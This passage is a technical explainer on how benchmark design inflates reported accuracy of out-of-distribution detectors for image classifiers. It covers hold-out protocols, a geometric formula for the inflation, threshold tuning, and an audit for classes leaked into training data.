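A common precaution is to split a dataset of unknown classes in two, tune the monitor on one half and report its score on the other. A good score on the second half shows that the monitor has not memorised individual images, but both halves come from the same collection. If all the images contain the same resizing noise, or all show plants, a monitor that learns to reject that noise or plants will do just as well on the second half and may fail on another dataset.

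### Testing on a third dataset

In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) proposed a test with three datasets. A developer fits the monitor to distinguish the known images from one unknown dataset, then measures its accuracy on a second unknown dataset not used in the fitting. They ran 308 such triplets, with datasets ranging from digits to 96 × 96 photographs, and compared the results with those from 46 ordinary pairs. Known and unknown images had equal weight, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

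The most extreme method trained a network directly to separate the known images from one unknown dataset. The network was almost perfect on new images from the same two datasets, but its average accuracy fell to 68% when the unknown images came from a third dataset. In general, the two-dataset test overstated accuracy more for methods that could adapt more freely to the unknown images. ODIN, which has only two settings and a threshold, did best on the larger and more varied images, but its average accuracy was still below 80%.

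Accuracy depends on the threshold as well as the score. A monitor may still rank images from the third dataset correctly but have its threshold in the wrong place, and these results don't separate poor ranking from a misplaced threshold.

### Withholding the target dataset

In *Dataset identity, not novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) instead used AUROC, which doesn't depend on a chosen threshold. They paired 11 ready-made ImageNet classifiers with five datasets of unknowns: SSB-hard, NINCO, iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. They also trained six kinds of network on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet, MNIST, SVHN, Textures and Places as unknowns.

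They cut the known test images into halves A and B, and each unknown dataset into two halves as well. For each target dataset, they then fitted the same kind of monitor in two ways:

- The "within" protocol fits it on A and the first half of the target dataset.
- The "hold-out" protocol fits it on A and the first halves of all the other unknown datasets.

Both monitors face the same test, which consists of B and the second half of the target. With Textures as the target, the first monitor has learned from 2,820 texture images and the second from none. Lee and Kang call the difference the inflation:

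inflation = average over the target datasets of (within AUROC − hold-out AUROC)

They needed a starting point with nothing to tune, so they devised a score called VarRatio. It uses the squared distances d₁ to d_C from an image's activations to the average activations of each of the C known classes, allowing for the spread of the training data as the Mahalanobis monitor does:

S = log(smallest distance) − log(variance of the distances)

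A known image normally lies close to one class and far from the rest. With three classes, its squared distances might be 2, 20 and 23, which have a variance of 86, so S = log 2 − log 86 = −3.8. An unknown image's squared distances might be 12, 15 and 18, which have a variance of 6, so S = log 12 − log 6 = 0.7. The higher score means the image is rated as more novel.

The table gives AUROC for monitors with progressively more parameters to fit. The "summary scores" are 13 standard quantities, such as the distance to the nearest class and the gap between the two highest logits. The "features" are all the activations in the layer before the output.

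| Monitor | ImageNet, within | ImageNet, hold-out | CIFAR-100, within | CIFAR-100, hold-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VarRatio, nothing fitted | 89.13% | 89.13% | 80.84% | 80.84% |
| One constant | 89.91% | 89.39% | 82.28% | 80.75% |
| 13 summary scores, linear | 92.09% | 90.15% | 85.23% | 80.42% |
| 13 summary scores, neural network | 93.37% | 89.84% | 87.62% | 79.77% |
| All features, linear | 98.91% | 91.65% | 94.51% | 74.70% |
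| All features, neural network | 99.08% | 91.41% | 94.21% | 74.54% |

On ImageNet, the linear fit on all features scores 98.91% on the datasets used to fit it, but 91.65% on a dataset it has not seen. This is still 2.5 points better than VarRatio, so fitting did help, but the gain is only about a quarter of that on the datasets used for fitting. On CIFAR-100, the same fit beats VarRatio by almost 14 points on the datasets used to fit it, but is 6 points worse than VarRatio on an unseen dataset.

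The difference is larger at a fixed threshold. On ImageNet, the linear fit's FPR@95 is 5.0% under the within protocol and 35.3% under the hold-out protocol. On CIFAR-100, it rises from 26.2% to 79.8%, which is higher than the 72.7% for VarRatio, a method that needs no fitting.

A single constant is much safer to tune. The monitor in the table's second row has one constant, α, and computes the smallest distance minus α times the variance. Lee and Kang also chose α on one designated validation dataset, as researchers often do, using OpenImage-O for ImageNet and TinyImageNet for CIFAR-100. AUROC was then 89.40% on ImageNet and 80.74% on CIFAR-100, within 0.02 points of the hold-out results, so tuning this way did not inflate the results. It also gained little, since VarRatio is 0.3 points lower on ImageNet and 0.1 points higher on CIFAR-100.

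The comparison is imperfect because both validation datasets are also among the test sets in the average. Zhang and colleagues use different classes for tuning and testing, but take them from the same collection.

### Recognising a dataset by its nearest classes

Ordinary overfitting, in which a model with too many parameters memorises its data, does not explain most of the inflation. Lee and Kang kept the 13 summary scores but increased the number of parameters in the model that combines them from 13 to about 540,000. On ImageNet, this raised the inflation only from 1.9 to 3.6 points and lowered the hold-out AUROC slightly, from 90.2% to 89.8%.

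The information used in fitting matters much more, especially whether it includes which known class an image resembles. For example, ImageNet has a class for daisies, and many of iNaturalist's plants probably lie closer to it than to most other classes. A monitor fitted on iNaturalist could learn to reject whatever lies near "daisy". That would catch more plants from the same collection but would not help detect stripes or furniture.

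To test this, Lee and Kang fitted one linear monitor on an image's distances to all the known classes, always listed in the same class order. They fitted another on the same distances sorted from smallest to largest, which hides each distance's class.

| Input | ImageNet, within | ImageNet, hold-out | CIFAR-100, within | CIFAR-100, hold-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances in class order | 98.4% | 90.1% | 93.0% | 76.1% |
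| The same distances, sorted | 92.1% | 88.9% | 86.9% | 80.0% |

The unsorted distances produced more inflation than the sorted ones on all 17 networks. Knowing the classes still helped somewhat on ImageNet, where the unsorted version stayed slightly ahead even on a withheld dataset, but the unsorted version fell behind on CIFAR-100.

### Inflation as a length and an angle

Lee and Kang derive a formula for the inflation when the monitor is linear. They assume that the known images and each unknown dataset form clouds of the same shape around different centres. Rescaling the features can then give every cloud a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

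1. Let Δ be the displacement of the target dataset, meaning the arrow from the centre of the known images to the centre of the target.
2. A linear monitor measures how far images lie along some direction w. If w has length 1, the two centres are w · Δ standard deviations apart along it.
3. This separation is greatest when w points along Δ, which is the direction that a monitor fitted on the target finds. The separation then equals |Δ|, the length of the arrow.
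4. A monitor fitted on the other datasets points along their mean displacement instead. If that direction makes an angle θ with Δ, the target's separation along it is |Δ| cos θ.
5. The difference between the two separations is

gap = |Δ| − |Δ| cos θ = |Δ| (1 − cos θ)

Suppose there are only two features, and the target's displacement is (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2. Two other datasets of equal size have displacements of (2, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), so their mean is (1.5, 0), which points along the first axis. The cosine of the angle between this mean and the target's displacement is 1.2 / 2 = 0.6. A monitor fitted on the target separates it from the known images by 2 standard deviations, and one fitted on the other datasets separates it by 1.2, so the gap is 2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8. If the scores follow bell curves, these separations give AUROCs of 92% and 80%.

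The formula helps to explain why the summary scores inflate so little. When the monitor uses only those scores, the unknown datasets lie in nearly the same direction from the known images, but their directions are quite different when it uses the features. On ImageNet, the 13 summary scores give an average displacement of 1.61 and a cosine of 0.891, so the predicted gap is 1.61 × 0.109 = 0.18. Thirteen random combinations of the features give a displacement of only 0.55, but their cosine is 0.403, so the predicted gap is larger, at 0.33. The measured gaps were 0.17 for the summary scores and 0.41 for the random combinations.

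The predicted and measured gaps had a rank correlation of 0.97 across 274 combinations of input and ImageNet classifier. But the formula describes ideal linear monitors fitted on unlimited data, and the gaps Lee and Kang measured ranged from three quarters to five thirds of the predicted size. The formula applies to neural networks only by analogy, and it doesn't explain why some inputs reveal more about the class than others. Lee and Kang also tested only two benchmarks and two kinds of fit.

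The formula requires no hold-out test, which Lee and Kang present as an advantage. The advantage is small in practice because the angle depends on the displacement of other unknown datasets, and a developer who has those datasets can run the hold-out test directly.

### What still carries over between datasets

A hold-out score depends on how many other datasets were available for fitting. With the unsorted distances on CIFAR-100, hold-out AUROC was 67.0% after fitting on one other dataset and 76.1% after fitting on five. It was still rising at five, so a developer with a more varied collection of datasets might get a higher score.

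Withholding a dataset from tuning also doesn't ensure that the monitor detects new classes. If most of the unknown datasets differ from ImageNet in the same way, such as in image cropping or compression, a monitor can learn that difference from four of them and apply it to the fifth. Lee and Kang count whatever carries over to the withheld dataset as novelty, but their experiment can't distinguish a shared difference in source from a difference in class.

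Their results for separate datasets are consistent with a shared source cue. For the linear fit on all features, the inflation was 2.8 points on OpenImage-O and 3.8 on iNaturalist, but 15.1 on SSB-hard, the only one of the five datasets that comes from ImageNet-21k. A monitor that had learned to recognise photographs from outside ImageNet's collection should fail there. But SSB-hard also has unknown classes that resemble the known ones, and it supplies 56% of all the unknown images, so withholding it leaves less than half of them for fitting.

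### Tuning on withheld classes

A developer could avoid outside datasets by making a split benchmark from the training data and tuning the monitor on that. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, after finding that the choice of tuning dataset can change which monitor ranks first on Zhang and colleagues' benchmarks.

Their method withholds a few randomly chosen classes, trains a new classifier on the rest, and looks for monitor settings that detect the withheld classes. It repeats this with other random choices and keeps the settings that work best on average. The developer then uses those settings with the original classifier, which was trained on all the classes. The method requires several extra rounds of training.

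Mondal and colleagues compared tuning on withheld classes with tuning on random noise images and on training images with small adversarial changes, which are designed to mislead the classifier. Tuning on withheld classes gave consistently better results for monitors with many settings and about the same results for monitors with few.

Lee and Kang tried the method on CIFAR-100 to choose their single constant. The result was worse than VarRatio, and the chosen value varied about tenfold depending on which classes they withheld. The two findings are compatible because Mondal and colleagues compared ways of tuning, while Lee and Kang compared tuning with not tuning. Mondal and colleagues also found little advantage for monitors that, like Lee and Kang's, have a single constant.

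### Choosing the threshold

Even a monitor with no other settings needs a threshold. Dang and colleagues tested how well a threshold chosen on one set of images works on another. They attached four monitors (MSP, the Mahalanobis distance, the box monitor and a score computed from all the logits) to two networks for each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, giving 24 monitors. They tested each one against nine threats, one at a time: three unknown datasets, three changes to the images (brightness, pixelation and blur) and three adversarial attacks.

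They chose each threshold on four different tuning sets:

- known images only
- known images and the threat in the test
- known images and the other eight threats
- known images and all nine threats.

Known images alone can be enough here because Dang and colleagues also want a monitor to reject mistakes on known classes, and those mistakes can stand in for the unknown threat. To choose the threshold, they maximised

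g-mean = √(share of wrong predictions rejected × share of correct predictions accepted)

They had first tried the F1 score, but in 116 of 864 experiments it led to a threshold that rejected every image.

Thresholds worked best when the tuning set contained the threat used in the test. When it didn't, tuning on known images alone gave a better g-mean than adding the eight other threats, and an F1 that was no worse. When the tuning set already contained the other eight, adding the tested threat made no significant difference, probably because the others outnumbered it.

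In one example, a Mahalanobis monitor on CIFAR-10 faced an adversarial attack. Its AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, was 84.8%. When the threshold was tuned on known images only, the monitor rejected 91% of wrong predictions and accepted 68% of correct ones. When the threshold was tuned on known images and the other eight threats, it rejected 61% of wrong predictions and accepted 84% of correct ones. Dang and colleagues picked this example because the tuning sets gave unusually different results.

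They combine all nine threats in their statistical tests and leave differences between kinds of threat to future work. The ranking of tuning sets might therefore differ for unknown classes alone.

*Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, by Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), gives separate results for unknown classes but doesn't compare tuning sets. They set up three monitors using only known images and tested them on three merged pairs of datasets. The table shows two of the monitors. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect monitor and 0 for guessing.

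| Known images | Unknown images | Monitor | Known images rejected | Unknown images accepted | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | Belgian traffic signs | Box monitor | 61% | 11% | 0.23 |
| German traffic signs | Belgian traffic signs | ODIN | 99% | 0% | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs | Box monitor | 72% | 16% | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs | ODIN | 61% | 10% | 0.23 |
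| German traffic signs | CIFAR-10 | Box monitor | 79% | 9% | 0.15 |
| German traffic signs | CIFAR-10 | ODIN | 100% | 2% | 0.07 |

The monitors caught most of the unknown images, but only by rejecting most of the known ones too. The third monitor, which tries to reconstruct each image, had an MCC of at most 0.05.

These results reveal more about setting thresholds than about the quality of the scores. Ferreira and colleagues set ODIN's threshold at the lowest confidence it gave to any training image. That should let nearly every known image through, yet ODIN rejected at least 99% of the known traffic signs, so the threshold was clearly wrong. ODIN might still have ranked known images above unknown ones. The classifier was also a very small network. Germany and Belgium share many road signs, so some of the "unknown" Belgian signs probably show known classes.

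### Trained classes mislabelled as unknown

A benchmark can also fail because its "unknown" class was in the classifier's training data. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes such a case with scanned documents, where a monitor's AUROC on memos was 32.6%, far worse than guessing. The classifier had learned memos as one of its classes, and the monitor's reference data included them, so the monitor correctly classified them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the classifier, AUROC rose to 91.1%.

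The case suggested a way to test for this kind of leak without retraining. The test flags a benchmark if a simple classifier trained with labels separates the "unknown" class from the known ones almost perfectly (an AUROC of at least 95%), but the better of two ordinary monitors scores below 65%. In trials on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the test detected 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and wrongly flagged one of 32 clean benchmarks.

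Balachandran then applied it to 24 standard merged pairs, using four classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. It flagged only one, a CIFAR-100 classifier with CIFAR-10 as the unknown set. Balachandran attributes this to the similarity between the two datasets, not to a leak. The audit did not cover ImageNet.

This is a different fault from the one Lee and Kang measured. The audit looks for "unknown" classes in the data the monitor learned as known. A monitor tuned on half of Textures and tested on the other half would pass the audit, because it never learned Textures as known.

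The audit can also miss contamination. It cleared the pair with CIFAR-10 as the known dataset and STL-10 as the unknown one, although nine of STL-10's ten classes are also in CIFAR-10 and only monkeys are new. The better monitor had an AUROC of 77% on one network and 80% on the other. Even if it ranked every monkey image above every CIFAR-10 image, its AUROC on the nine shared classes would be at least (77 − 10) / 0.9 = 74% on the first network and 78% on the second, assuming equal numbers of images per class. The monitors were therefore detecting a change of dataset among images of classes the classifier already knew.
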